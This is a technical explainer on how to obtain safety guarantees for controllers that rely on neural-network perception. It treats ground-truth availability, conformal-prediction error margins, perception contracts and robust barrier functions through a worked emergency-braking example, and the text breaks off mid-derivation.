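# Guarantees for learned perception in control systems, with and without ground truth at runtime

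## What is ground truth, and when does a controller get to see it?

Driver-assistance systems, drones and mobile robots increasingly rely on learned perception. A neural network turns camera, lidar or radar data into numbers, such as the distance to the next car, and a controller acts on those numbers. The control stack is the whole chain, from the sensors through perception and planning to the controller and the machine it moves. Engineers can prove a good deal about the later part of this chain, since a braking car obeys simple equations of motion. The network has no comparable specification. Luca Carlone, an associate professor at MIT, explained in an article that Nautilus republished from the Quanta Abstractions blog that the control module rests on well-established technology, but nothing guarantees that the perception results it acts on are correct.

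The guarantees possible for such a system depend heavily on when, if ever, perception's output can be compared with the truth. Ground truth here means the actual value of what perception estimates or forecasts, or a measurement trusted enough to stand in for it. Perception error is the difference between perception's output and ground truth. Other definitions are looser. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines ground truth as the value attached to a labelled item of data, and notes that this value need not match the real world. CEOS's *Ground Truth*, an entry in a glossary for Earth-observation satellites, describes it as another measurement, not necessarily more accurate than the instrument under test. Both warnings apply to cars, where the measurement used as ground truth may be noisy or late.

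### The loop from state to action

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the loop in a form that suits almost any perception-based controller. At time step t the physical system has a true state x(t); for a car behind another car, this includes its own speed and the distance between the two. A sensor turns the state into a signal, say an image. The image also depends on the environment e, which covers light, rain, fog and whatever else changes the picture without being part of the state. The network then turns the image into an estimate. Miao and colleagues fold sensor and network into a single function h, so the estimate is h(x(t), e). The controller g maps the estimate to an action, such as a brake command. Finally the dynamics f, which is to say the physics of the machine, take the true state and the action to the next state:

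x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e)))

The true state enters this equation in two places. It enters f directly, because the car covers the real distance even if the estimate is wrong. It reaches g only through h, so the controller gets only an estimate of x(t), which fog or glare may have made inaccurate. The controller's action also affects the next image, because it affects the next state. A car that brakes late gets closer views of the obstacle than one that brakes early, so the errors along one approach are not independent draws from one fixed distribution.

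### A car approaching a stopped car

As an example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h, or about 45 mph) towards a stopped car and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, 400/10 = 40 m, and the stop takes four seconds. A camera with a neural network estimates the distance to the stopped car 20 times a second. The car covers 1 m between frames at 20 m/s, and slows by 0.25 m/s per frame once it brakes. For simplicity, the example assumes that the brakes act at once and that the car knows its own speed.

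If the network overestimates the distance by only 3 m, a controller that brakes at an estimated 40 m actually brakes at 37 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s (roughly 20 km/h).

The figures are ordinary. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) requires automatic emergency braking systems to demand braking of at least 5.0 m/s². According to the release notes *openpilot 0.9.9*, the company comma's driver-assistance model runs at 20 frames a second. The speed is more demanding than the UN regulation, which covers only 10 to 60 km/h and requires passenger cars to avoid hitting a stationary car only up to 40 km/h. It is well within the range of the American standard, FMVSS 127, which requires cars to avoid hitting a lead vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

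Now suppose the stopped car is 70 m away and consider three outputs that the perception system might issue. (The ISO/IEC vocabulary calls all of them predictions, whether or not they concern the future; it helps to say "estimate" for the present and "forecast" for what comes later.)

The first is an estimate of the present distance, 70 m. Fifty milliseconds later, the network estimates a new distance from a new image, and neither the image nor the estimate shows what the old distance really was. Comparing successive estimates catches erratic errors but misses a constant one, because the estimates of a network that always reads 3 m too long still fall by the correct 1 m per frame. Unless someone fits a better sensor, the controller never gets the ground truth for this output.

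If the system forecasts that the camera's next reading will be 69 m, it can check that forecast when the next frame arrives. It has to wait 20 frames to check a forecast of the reading one second ahead, such as 50 m if the car does not brake. By then it has issued many more forecasts that it cannot yet check.

However, these forecasts are about the camera's reading. If we treat them as forecasts of the true distance, the later reading can check them only as well as it measures that distance, and the constant 3 m offset passes every such check. Waiting therefore provides ground truth only for quantities that the machine can measure well at that later time.

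### The online and the offline setting

In the online setting, the system can compare its predictions with ground truth shortly after making them. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) studies a robot that plans a path among pedestrians. When the robot chooses its path, it has only forecasts of where people will walk. It then observes where they went and can use that record for its next decision.

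In the offline setting, ground truth exists only in data collected before deployment. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, assume that the true state was available during an earlier calibration phase but is unavailable once the system is in use, and they limit their framework to cases where such calibration data exist. A simulator is a convenient source of such data. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses 4,000 simulated runs of a small car that must climb a hill, with a neural network that estimates the car's position from images. Because the simulator holds the true position, the perception error at every step can be calculated by subtraction. Relying on stored data requires assuming that the data at runtime follow the same distribution, which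 *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) calls "no distribution shift".

The online and offline settings differ in when ground truth arrives, but engineers also use "online" for any computation that runs during operation. Jahanshahi and Chen propose an "online safety filter" that corrects the control action in real time, but their work belongs to the offline setting because no ground truth arrives while the filter runs. Similarly, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, use "online verification" to mean checking a partly completed run against its specification.

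One car can be in both the online and offline settings at once. *Hierarchical Adaptable and Transferable Networks (HATN) for Driving Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes a predictor with two levels. One identifies what another driver intends to do, and the other forecasts the path the driver will take to do it. The path forecaster adapts during the drive because the path soon becomes visible, but the intention level stays fixed because a driver's true intention is not directly observable in real time. *Transferable and Adaptable Driving Behavior Prediction* (2022) makes the same distinction because labels for intention become available only after a long delay. In the braking example, the forecast of the next reading is in the online setting, while the distance estimate, with only a camera on board, is in the offline one. The setting therefore has to be determined for each output separately.

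### Where truth can come from during operation

The easiest way to get ground truth is to wait. *T4P* (2024), a method for adapting forecasts of road users' movements, relies on the task's "auto-labeling nature". After a delay, the system can compare the path that a vehicle or pedestrian actually took with the earlier forecast. It need not always wait for the full forecast horizon. The method in *Transferable and Adaptable Driving Behavior Prediction* begins to adapt after observing one new step of the real path. A one-second forecast that lists all 20 intermediate readings could thus be partly checked after 50 milliseconds, though checking the first step may reveal little about the twentieth.

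A second sensor can measure the same quantity at the same moment. If the braking car has a good radar, even the camera's estimate of the present distance can be checked against a measurement, so that output moves into the online setting. Often the controller should simply use the radar. A second sensor is useful as ground truth mainly where it works only some of the time, or only at close range, and the camera has to cover the rest.

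A robot can also get a better look at an object later, when it is closer. In *Learning Long-Range Perception Using Self-Supervision from Short-Range Sensors and Odometry* (2018), a robot has to detect distant obstacles with its camera, while its proximity sensor detects them reliably but only when they are near. The robot uses the later proximity readings, together with a record of how far it has moved, to label the earlier camera frames, and it can gather these labels during normal operation. *Online Self-supervised Scene Segmentation for Micro Aerial Vehicles* (2018) does something similar on a small drone. It uses geometry measured nearby to produce labels in real time, and these labels train a classifier for the distant parts of the image.

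The braking car could do this with a parking sensor. Suppose it stops, the sensor measures a gap of 1 m, and the car has travelled 59 m since a particular frame, as measured by wheel rotation. If the other car has not moved, the true distance at that frame was 60 m, so an estimate of 63 m was 3 m too long. The car can only calculate this error after it has stopped, but the result could help with the next stop.

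The remaining source of ground truth is a human label. A remote operator might look at an image and confirm that the object ahead is a car and not a shadow. People are much worse at estimating distances from an image. They are also slow, and the approaching car travels 20 m for every second they spend thinking.

Labels that a company adds to recordings after a trip are offline data, even when the recordings come from cars in daily use. Comma asks its users to upload driving data, and the release notes *openpilot 0.10* describe training in which a second model, with access to what happened later in the recording, supervises the driving model. The car did not have that later information during the trip. Such labels may greatly improve the next software version, but a car that is braking now cannot use them to check its estimates. A large fleet also does not guarantee complete data. Before that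 release, comma's filtering discarded 78% of low-speed frames from the training of its lead-car detector; afterwards it still discarded 52%.

### Four kinds of claim

"The system is safe" can mean several things that differ in strength and in the evidence they need. For the braking car, with invented figures, they might read as follows:

- Exact over a stated set: from every starting distance between 60 m and 100 m, and with every perception error of up to 3 m, a car that brakes at the first estimate of 44 m or less stops before contact.
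- Probabilistic for a new case: on the next approach, the perception error stays within 3 m from the first frame to the last with probability at least 95%.
- Average over a long run: over 10,000 one-second forecasts, about 5% at most miss by more than the stated margin.
- Empirical: in 200 test approaches on a dry track, the car stopped in time 198 times.

In the example, 3 m of the extra margin covers the error and 1 m covers the distance travelled between frames. An exact claim has no exceptions within the set it covers. Miao and colleagues call a system safe over a set of environments and starting states if no run from any of them ever enters an unsafe state. A single crash inside the set would therefore prove that the mathematics or one of the assumptions was wrong. Nautilus compares this to a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 mph, so that a driver who keeps the needle 5 mph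 below the limit never speeds. The guarantee depends on the error never exceeding that bound. Mitra's group calls the corresponding bound for learned perception a perception contract, and obtaining one that holds is the hard part.

Probabilistic guarantees allow for some failures. Lindemann and colleagues contrast exhaustive verification, which checks all possible behaviours of a system, with statistical verification, which covers all but a chosen fraction of them and works better with learned components. Jahanshahi and Chen's guarantee is statistical. It bounds the estimation error at all sampling times of one new run simultaneously, with a probability that the engineer chooses. They point out that this probability is an average over runs and does not apply to any particular state or trajectory. If foggy nights are rare in the data, the bound could hold in 95% of runs overall but in a much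 smaller share of runs on foggy nights.

The long-run claim of Lekeufack and colleagues concerns the average loss over the whole sequence of decisions, which may exceed the chosen level only by an amount that shrinks as the sequence grows. The claim does not assume that the future resembles the past. It holds even if an adversary chose the data, provided that sufficiently cautious behaviour would keep the loss low. In their pedestrian example, the aim is an average distance of at least 2 m from people, so one moment at 0.5 m and another at 3.5 m would satisfy it.

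Empirical claims report what happened. Comma tested its new lead-car detection in 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car, at various speeds. Miao and colleagues tested their correction in 45 simulated scenarios where the original perception system had led to safety violations, and it preserved safety in 33. They attribute the remaining failures to perception errors that exceeded a bound built from data. One paper can therefore contain both an exact definition of safety and an empirical result. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) says that collision-free runs support a formal certificate but do not replace one. Tests are more conclusive when they reveal failures. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the American road-safety regulator proposed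 on 24 November 2026 to move the main deadline for its braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031, citing tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light.

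## What can stored data promise about perception errors?

The braking car has no access to the true distance while it drives, so a bound on the errors in its camera estimates has to come from earlier recordings. Suppose a test team drives the car towards a stopped vehicle many times with a lidar on the roof, treats the lidar's distance as ground truth, and stores the errors. Split conformal prediction uses these errors to compute a margin that a new error stays within with a chosen probability. It works for any network and any distribution of errors, but the new error must be exchangeable with the stored ones, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order.

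### The rank argument

Take the errors from n stored cases and add the error from one new case, which nobody can measure. These n+1 errors are exchangeable if their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution always are. Now sort all n+1 errors by size. If they are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to land in each of the n+1 places (ties only help), so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n+1). That happens exactly when the new error is no larger than the k-th smallest of the stored errors, which the team does know. If the team accepts a miss with probability α, it therefore takes

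k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and uses the k-th smallest stored error as the margin. Coverage is then at least 1−α. Lindemann and colleagues, whose survey sets out this proof, add that coverage is also at most 1−α+1/(n+1) if the errors have a continuous distribution, so the margin is not needlessly wide.

With 99 stored cases and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 3 m, the margin is 3 m and coverage lies between 95% and 96%. With α = 1%, k is 99 and the margin is the largest stored error, say 5 m. With 98 cases and the same α, k is still 99, which is more than the number of stored errors, so the only valid margin is infinite. In general, n has to be at least (1−α)/α for the margin to be finite. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* arrives at almost the same number for robot warning systems. It describes how to tune an alarm so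 that it misses fewer than a share ε of unsafe situations, using as few as 1/ε data points.

"Split" means that engineers train the network on one part of the data and calculate the errors on another. They do this because a network usually makes smaller errors on its training images, and those errors would not be exchangeable with errors on new images.

The team may define "error" as it likes, provided that it does so before looking at the calibration data. Only an overestimate of the distance makes the car brake too late, so for braking the team can score each estimate by how far it exceeds the true distance and ignore underestimates. Errors may also grow with distance, which is Lindemann and colleagues' example of errors whose spread varies from case to case. A network that overestimates by 5% is 8 m out at 160 m but only about 2 m out at 44 m, where the car has to decide. A margin in metres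 would have to allow for the 8 m, so the car would brake at an estimate of 49 m. With a margin in percent, it could wait until the estimate fell to about 43 m. Lindemann and colleagues point out that no choice of score can give the same coverage for every possible image without further assumptions, such as a finite set of possible inputs.

### What the probability refers to

The probability 1−α is an average over random draws of both the new case and the calibration set, so testing it by experiment requires fresh calibration data in every repetition. Lindemann and colleagues did this in a small simulation of a robot with noisy sensors, using a coverage target of 95%. Over 500 repetitions, coverage was 96.3% with 100 calibration cases, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000, all within the expected random variation.

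A car maker calibrates only once. Its 99 approaches might by bad luck include none with a low sun, and then the largest stored error is too small for every car that uses it. Once the data are collected, coverage is a fixed but unknown number. Over all the calibration sets that the car maker might have collected, this number follows a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−v and v, where v is (n+1)α rounded down (again for continuous errors). With 99 approaches and α = 1%, v is 1, and the chance that true coverage is below c is c to the power of 99.

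Setting c to 0.99 gives 0.37, so there is a 37% chance that the team's margin covers fewer than 99% of new approaches, even though coverage averages 99% over calibration sets. With 95% confidence, the team can claim only that the margin covers at least 97.0% of new approaches.

More data narrow the gap. If the margin is the largest of n errors, the team can claim 99% coverage with 95% confidence once 0.99 to the power of n falls below 0.05, which takes 299 approaches. The survey also gives a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average differs from its expected value, but this formula requires roughly 15,000 approaches for the same claim.

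### Frames or whole approaches

In the braking example, a "case" could be a single frame or a whole approach, and the two need very different amounts of data. Suppose an approach lasts ten seconds, or 200 frames, starting about 160 m away and ending when the car stops. The car maker accepts a 1% risk that the error exceeds the margin at any point in the approach.

If the team calibrates frame by frame, it can use the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of 200 frames fails is at most the sum of the 200 separate probabilities. Splitting the 1% equally leaves α = 0.00005 per frame. The team then needs at least (1−α)/α = 19,999 calibration frames, and the margin is the largest error among them.

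At 20 frames a second, less than 17 minutes of video contains that many frames, but frames from one drive are not exchangeable with a frame from the next drive. Neighbouring frames show the same obstacle in the same light through the same dirty lens, so their errors are similar. Shuffling the frames of several drives would remove this similarity between neighbours, so the order matters.

In the extreme case, the error is constant within each drive and varies only between drives. A hundred drives then yield 20,000 frames but only 100 different errors. The next drive's error exceeds all of them with probability 1/101, and it does so in every frame. This is about 200 times the intended risk per frame. The frame-by-frame calculation is therefore valid only with 19,999 separate drives.

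Scoring each approach by its largest error avoids the problem. Each approach then contributes one number, and 99 approaches are enough for a margin that holds in every frame of an approach with probability at least 99%. The 99 approaches contain 19,800 frames, almost as many as before, but the team has to set up 99 drives instead of 19,999.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) applies the same technique to forecasts of where other road users or robots will go. It scores each recorded run by its largest forecast error, separately for each forecast horizon, so the claims for one step ahead and ten steps ahead are separate. Combining them would again require the union bound, or a single score for all horizons.

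The approaches still have to vary in the same ways that future approaches will. If the team drives all 99 on one sunny afternoon at one track, its margin applies only to sunny afternoons at that track.

### How a margin can undo its own guarantee

The controller also affects whether the cases are exchangeable. Its actions influence the images that follow, so adopting a new margin can change the errors that the margin is supposed to bound. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025) call this effect closed-loop distribution shift in *Perceive With Confidence*.

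The simplest braking controller mostly avoids this problem. Until the first brake command, the car travels at 20 m/s whatever the margin is, and afterwards it brakes at full force and no longer uses the camera. The only effect of a wider margin is that the controller uses fewer frames of the same approach.

A controller built for a more comfortable ride would adjust the brakes at every frame. With a wider margin, it brakes earlier and more gently. The car is then slower at 40 m than in the recordings, its nose dips less, and it spends more frames at distances where the network may be unreliable. The stored approaches come from the old controller, so the next approach is no longer exchangeable with them.

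The team can record new approaches and recalibrate, but this yields another margin, which changes the controller again. The process is not guaranteed to settle, and after every round the new margin is valid for the controller that the team has just replaced.

### Covering every position in a room

Dixit and colleagues avoid this circularity with a score that does not depend on the robot's route. Their robot has to cross a room full of chairs, and a pre-trained network estimates from its sensor data which parts of the room are occupied. Each calibration case is a whole room. They sampled 2,000 robot states and, for each of 400 simulated rooms, recorded the worst perception error over those states. The score includes positions the robot may never visit, and it stays the same if the controller changes. New rooms from the same source are therefore exchangeable with the calibration rooms, whatever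 route the robot takes.

*Perceive With Confidence* aims for a margin that holds in at least 85% of new rooms. Its guarantee has the Beta form, with 99% confidence, so it applies to the calibration set in hand but requires a somewhat wider margin. Setting the margin to the 341st smallest of the 400 scores would give an average coverage of 85%. Reaching 85% with 99% confidence takes about the 357th smallest, which corresponds to an average coverage of about 89%.

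The resulting margin was 0.73 m. A baseline that scored each room by its average error over the sampled states, rather than its worst, gave a margin of 0.02 m. (An appendix gives the two margins as 0.75 m and 0.05 m.) Evidently the network was accurate at most positions and badly wrong at a few. The smaller margin would be fine for a robot that visited positions at random, but a planner searches for free space, and it treats a chair that the network has missed as free space. It may therefore steer the robot towards the places where perception is worst.

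The wide margin also closes gaps between obstacles. If every obstacle grows by 0.73 m on all sides, a 1.4 m gap between two chairs disappears, and the robot has to find another way round or give up.

Dixit and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated rooms and 30 physical ones, and reported up to 40% better safety than the baselines. In the physical rooms, 27 of the 30 trials (90%) were safe. If the trials are independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 73.5% to 97.9%. This includes the 85% target, so the result is compatible with the target but does not confirm it. If the true rate were exactly 85%, 27 or more of 30 trials would still be safe about a third of the time. Raising the lower end of the interval to 85% would take around 200 physical rooms at the same success rate.

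Even 200 physical rooms would not test the theorem, because they are not exchangeable with the simulated rooms used for calibration. The simulated rooms contained one to five chairs, whereas the physical rooms contained four to eight, and the robot saw them through real sensors. The 85% guarantee therefore does not apply to the physical rooms. Lindemann and colleagues mention the gap between simulation and reality as a typical reason why exchangeability fails. The 27 safe trials suggest that a margin of 0.73 m was still large enough in real rooms. However, safety is a weaker condition than coverage, since a robot can cross a room safely even if the margin fails in a corner that it never enters.

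For the braking car, the equivalent would be 400 combinations of road, weather and stopped vehicle. In each, the team would look for the largest overestimate across every distance, speed and brake pressure that any controller might produce. A simulator can do this overnight, but it would take a very long time on a test track, where the team could probably test only a few speeds and braking levels.

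*Perceive with Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) later extended the work for a journal. According to Binny and Dixit, that version provides safety guarantees only for static environments and requires a sampling-based planner, which builds its route from a finite set of candidate positions. The restriction to static environments is more serious. Pedestrians may react to the car, for example by stepping back when it rolls forward, and then a street no longer has a fixed worst perception error.

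### Recalibrating in rounds

If other people react, one can still recalibrate repeatedly and try to control the process. Binny and Dixit give conditions under which it settles. In each round, they record runs with the current controller, calculate new margins and deploy a controller that uses them. The rounds converge if the product of two sensitivities is below 1, namely how strongly the margin changes with the recorded behaviour and how strongly the behaviour changes with the margin. Each change is then smaller than the one before, and the margin approaches a value that recalibration no longer alters. In simulations with two and three interacting agents, success rates improved by up to 9.6% over other methods based on conformal prediction.

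The guarantee holds for the final controller. Until then, each margin is based on runs with the previous controller, so the early rounds have no guarantee. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not with real pedestrians.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want a guarantee for every round of policy updates. They use adversarially robust conformal prediction, which widens a margin so that it still holds if an attacker shifts the data by up to a stated amount. Here the car's own policy update causes the shift instead of an attacker, and the stated amount is the largest change in other people's behaviour that the update could cause.

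In their running example, a car predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps clear of a tube around it with radius r. After round j, recorded runs give a radius q(j) that is valid for the current policy. The radius for the next policy has to satisfy

r(j+1) ≥ q(j) + β × (change in the car's commands)

where β bounds how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in the commands. The condition is circular, because the new commands depend on the new radius. The authors therefore assume that the planner is not too sensitive either, and that its commands change by at most a factor L times the change in radius. With κ = βL, the condition becomes

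r(j+1) ≥ q(j) + κ |r(j+1) − r(j)|

For κ below 1, the smallest solution is (q(j) + κ r(j))/(1+κ) if the measured radius is no larger than the current one. Otherwise it is (q(j) − κ r(j))/(1−κ).

The braking car could use the same rule for its margin if its perception errors depended on its driving in this bounded way. Suppose it starts with a safe margin of 10 m, tests show that 3 m would have been enough, and κ is 0.5. The next margin is (3 + 5)/1.5, or about 5.3 m. If the tests keep showing 3 m, the following margins are 3.8 m and 3.3 m. If the car instead uses a margin of 3 m and tests show that it needs 3.5 m, the rule raises the margin to 4 m rather than 3.5 m, because the correction might make the errors grow.

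Besides the two sensitivities, the method assumes that the team knows a safe starting margin and can collect fresh, independent runs in every round. The team can usually find a safe starting margin by choosing a very large one. Bounding the sensitivity of pedestrians is much harder, because some people stop when a car brakes, others walk faster, and nobody has a proven bound on the difference. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow β to be estimated from data, but the guarantee then depends on how good the estimate is. β also accumulates over the time steps of an episode. If each step can amplify a small difference, β grows exponentially with episode length, and for long episodes the rule may hardly allow the margin to shrink.

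The method was tested in two simulations, both with a target of 90% coverage. In one, a car has to pass a pedestrian who moves away from it, and the predictor is deliberately built to ignore this reaction. Each round used 1,000 runs. With the robust rule, the radius shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78 m and coverage stayed on target. Methods that kept the radius from their first calibration used about 0.54 m, and their coverage fell to nearly zero. Plain recalibration, which adopts the latest measured radius, also fell to nearly zero coverage in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. This is fairly direct evidence that recalibration can invalidate its own guarantee, although the scenario was designed to produce a strong reaction.

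The other simulation had one drone flying among five others. The first calibration gave a radius of 1.31 m, but the drone had started with a radius of 8 m, and with κ = 0.6 the rule allowed the radius to shrink only to 3.82 m. The drone therefore gave the others far more room than necessary in the first few rounds. This extra caution was temporary in this case, since by round five the radius had shrunk to 1.02 m, less than the fixed methods kept.

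The drone experiment gives little evidence about safety, because every method, including the simplest, avoided all collisions. According to the paper, the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so their behaviour hardly changed with the policy. The convergence theorem doesn't cover the experiment, because it requires κ below 1/3 and the experiment used 0.6. The policy converged anyway, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The experiment also used the largest of five separate radii, one per drone. The theorem guarantees 90% coverage for each drone, which by the union bound guarantees only 50% for all five at once. Measured coverage still stayed above 90%, perhaps partly because the statistical correction for 200 runs per round is very conservative. To reach 90%, it uses the 198th smallest of 200 errors.

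Both methods that work in rounds handle path forecasts, which anyone can check after each run. To apply them to camera estimates, the team would need labelled runs in every round, and the errors would have to change smoothly with the car's behaviour. Learned detectors often lack this smoothness, since a network may recognise a chair from one position and miss it from another half a metre away. For a robot among furniture, taking the worst error over all positions seems better, because it needs no bound on sensitivity and no further rounds. That option is not available among people, so it is hard to avoid some assumption about how they react.

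### Environments unlike the stored ones

The margin from *Perceive With Confidence* accounts for a new controller in a familiar kind of room, and the methods that work in rounds account for familiar people reacting to a new policy. All of these methods assume that the next environment comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. If the 99 approaches took place in dry daylight, they guarantee no level of coverage on a snowy night. The car would keep using the same margin in the snow, and the method would not detect that it had become too small.

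A team can sometimes correct for a known difference between the stored data and the road. If foggy approaches are rarer in the data, the team can give them more weight, but it has to estimate how much rarer they are. Weighting does not help with conditions that are missing from the data altogether. Robust conformal prediction can add a margin for a shift of limited size, but someone has to state that limit in advance, and recordings from dry days do not show how much snow adds to the error. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines robust conformal prediction with generative priors to plan safely in such cases. Adaptive conformal inference instead widens the margin after misses, which requires ground truth during the drive.

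## How does a bound on perception errors become a guarantee about the controlled system?

A margin from stored data describes only the camera's errors. To rule out a collision, the team also has to prove that the car stops in time whenever the errors stay within the margin. The three-line proof for the braking car assumes that the car starts at least 60 m away at 20 m/s, brakes fully at the first estimate of 44 m or less, and never misjudges the distance by more than 3 m.

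1. The car moves 1 m between frames, so unless it is already braking, one frame falls at a true distance of more than 40 m and at most 41 m.
2. In that frame, the estimate is at most 41 + 3 = 44 m.
3. The car therefore starts to brake in that frame or an earlier one, while it still has more than the 40 m it needs.

Under full braking, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the car still has room to stop. At speeds up to 20 m/s, the states in which it can still stop form an invariant set, a set the controlled system never leaves once inside.

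The proof fails if the error exceeds the bound in one critical frame. Suppose the network normally overestimates the distance by 3 m, which the bound permits. At 41.1 m the estimate is 44.1 m, so the car doesn't brake. In the next frame, at 40.1 m, the usual estimate of 43.1 m would trigger the brakes, but a reflection raises it to 45 m. The car therefore brakes one frame later, at 39.1 m, and hits the obstacle at 3 m/s (about 11 km/h). Over the 200 frames of the approach, the reflection raises the average error by only about 1 cm. If the reflection lasts for ten frames, the car brakes at 30.1 m and hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s.

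Errors in other frames matter much less. An overestimate at 80 m is harmless because the car should not brake there anyway, and an underestimate only makes it stop early.

### Perception contracts

The braking proof combines a claim about the network with a claim about the car. A perception contract keeps them apart. It assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted perception outputs, and it has to meet two conditions:

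- Conformance: in every state and environment that the claim covers, perception's output h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state x in some invariant set without unsafe states, and for every output y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is again in that set.

Conformance and correctness together imply safety by induction. If the current state x is in the invariant set, conformance guarantees that the output is in M(x), and correctness then guarantees that the next state is also in the invariant set.

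Correctness doesn't involve images, so the team can prove it exactly from the equations of motion, as in the three lines above. The proof holds only if those equations are accurate. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop and the proof no longer applies. Conformance is harder to establish because it depends on the network and everything that might appear in front of the camera. A team can try to prove it for a restricted model of the images, such as a learned image generator, or support it with data, in which case it holds only with some probability.

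The proof for the braking car needs a much weaker contract than the obvious one, which requires every estimate to be within 3 m of the true distance. A weaker contract could permit any estimate when the true distance is more than 41 m, and any estimate up to 44 m when it is between 40 m and 41 m. A network that overestimates by 8 m at a true distance of 160 m violates the obvious contract but may still satisfy the weaker one.

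The looser contract also simplifies calibration. In each of the 99 recorded approaches, the team can use the lidar to find the frame that fell between 40 m and 41 m and score the approach by the overestimate in that frame alone. If the largest of the 99 scores is at most 3 m, the margin of 3 m is valid for the next approach with probability at least 99%. When the margin is valid, the car stops. However, this contract suits only a controller that brakes once and fully, because a controller that adjusts the brakes in every frame needs a bound in every frame.

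A contract can also be used in reverse, to narrow down the true states that could have produced an output. In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) estimate such a set of states directly from data. They use Gaussian processes, which return a probability distribution for an unknown quantity instead of a single value. From each perceived state, their estimator computes an ellipsoid that contains the true state with high probability. They then train a neural controller together with a certificate that it tolerates this uncertainty. If training fails, the algorithm collects more perception data and tries again.

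If two very different states produce the same output, no controller can tell them apart, and more samples do not help. The algorithm then returns a list of the problematic outputs, which shows the designer where perception has to improve. The guarantee requires the errors to follow the Gaussian-process model, a considerably stronger assumption than exchangeability.

### Adding the error to a barrier condition

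A controller that adjusts the brakes continuously needs a rule for how hard to brake at any moment. Control barrier functions provide one. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is at least zero in every safe state, and requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If h is large, it may fall quickly, but at zero it may not fall at all, so the system never crosses into the unsafe states.

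For the braking car, h can be d − v²/10, the distance that would remain if the car braked fully to a stop, where d is the current distance and v is the speed. If the car decelerates at u, h changes at the rate −v + vu/5. If α(h) equals h, in metres per second, then at 20 m/s and a distance of 60 m, h is 20 m and the car need not brake. At the same speed, it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 50 m, and fully at 40 m.

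This works if the car knows the true distance. If the estimate is 3 m too long, the car brakes too gently. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore add a margin to the inequality. Write p(x) for the rate at which h changes without any control action and q(x)u for the effect of the action u. The controller has only the estimate x̂, and the action has to satisfy

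p(x̂) + q(x̂)u − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

Here ε is the largest possible estimation error given the current image. The Lipschitz constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ bound how much p, α(h) and q can change per unit of error in the state. The subtracted term is the most that the error could overstate the margin in the original condition, so if the inequality holds at the estimate, the original condition holds at the true state. L₃ is multiplied by the size of the action, so stronger actions need a larger margin if their effect depends on the uncertain part of the state.

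The braking car's speed is known, and neither p = −v nor q = v/5 depends on the distance. For distance errors, L₁ and L₃ are therefore zero, and L₂ is 1. With ε = 3 m, the margin has the same effect as subtracting 3 m from every distance estimate.

The theorem is exact, but it assumes a valid ε, valid Lipschitz constants and an action that satisfies the inequality for every estimate that can occur. This last assumption can fail even for the braking car. At a true distance of 40 m and an estimate of 37 m, the inequality requires braking at 6.5 m/s², but the car can brake at only 5 m/s². Full braking still prevents the collision, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Dean and colleagues mention that designers often add a slack variable, which lets the controller violate the inequality for a penalty. The computer can then always find an action, but the theorem may not cover it. They also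 assume that the measurement is a fixed function of the state and determines the state uniquely, which excludes random noise and changing fog.

The theorem also describes a controller that reacts continuously, and a camera with 20 frames a second does not allow this. Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, let the controller hold each action for a while. They use a margin Δ larger than the error bound, and the controller has to update its action after a time of

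(Δ − error bound) / (maximum speed at which the state can change)

For the braking car, the relevant speed is 20 m/s. With Δ = 4 m and an error bound of 3 m, the time is 1/20 s, exactly one frame. The three-line proof uses the same 4 m.

### Staying where perception works

So far the error bound has applied wherever the car goes. A bound measured on recorded drives may hold only near the recorded states, and closed-loop distribution shift can take the car away from them. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, give conditions under which this does not happen. They consider systems with known linear dynamics and combine two inequalities:

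error ≤ R + S × deviation

deviation ≤ D + φ × error

The deviation is the distance between the current state and the training data. R is the largest error on the training data, and S is the rate at which the error can grow as the system moves away from them. D is the deviation that would occur even with perfect perception, and φ is the controller's sensitivity, meaning the largest deviation that an error of one unit can cause. Each deviation depends only on earlier errors, so the argument can proceed step by step and is not circular. Substituting one inequality into the other gives

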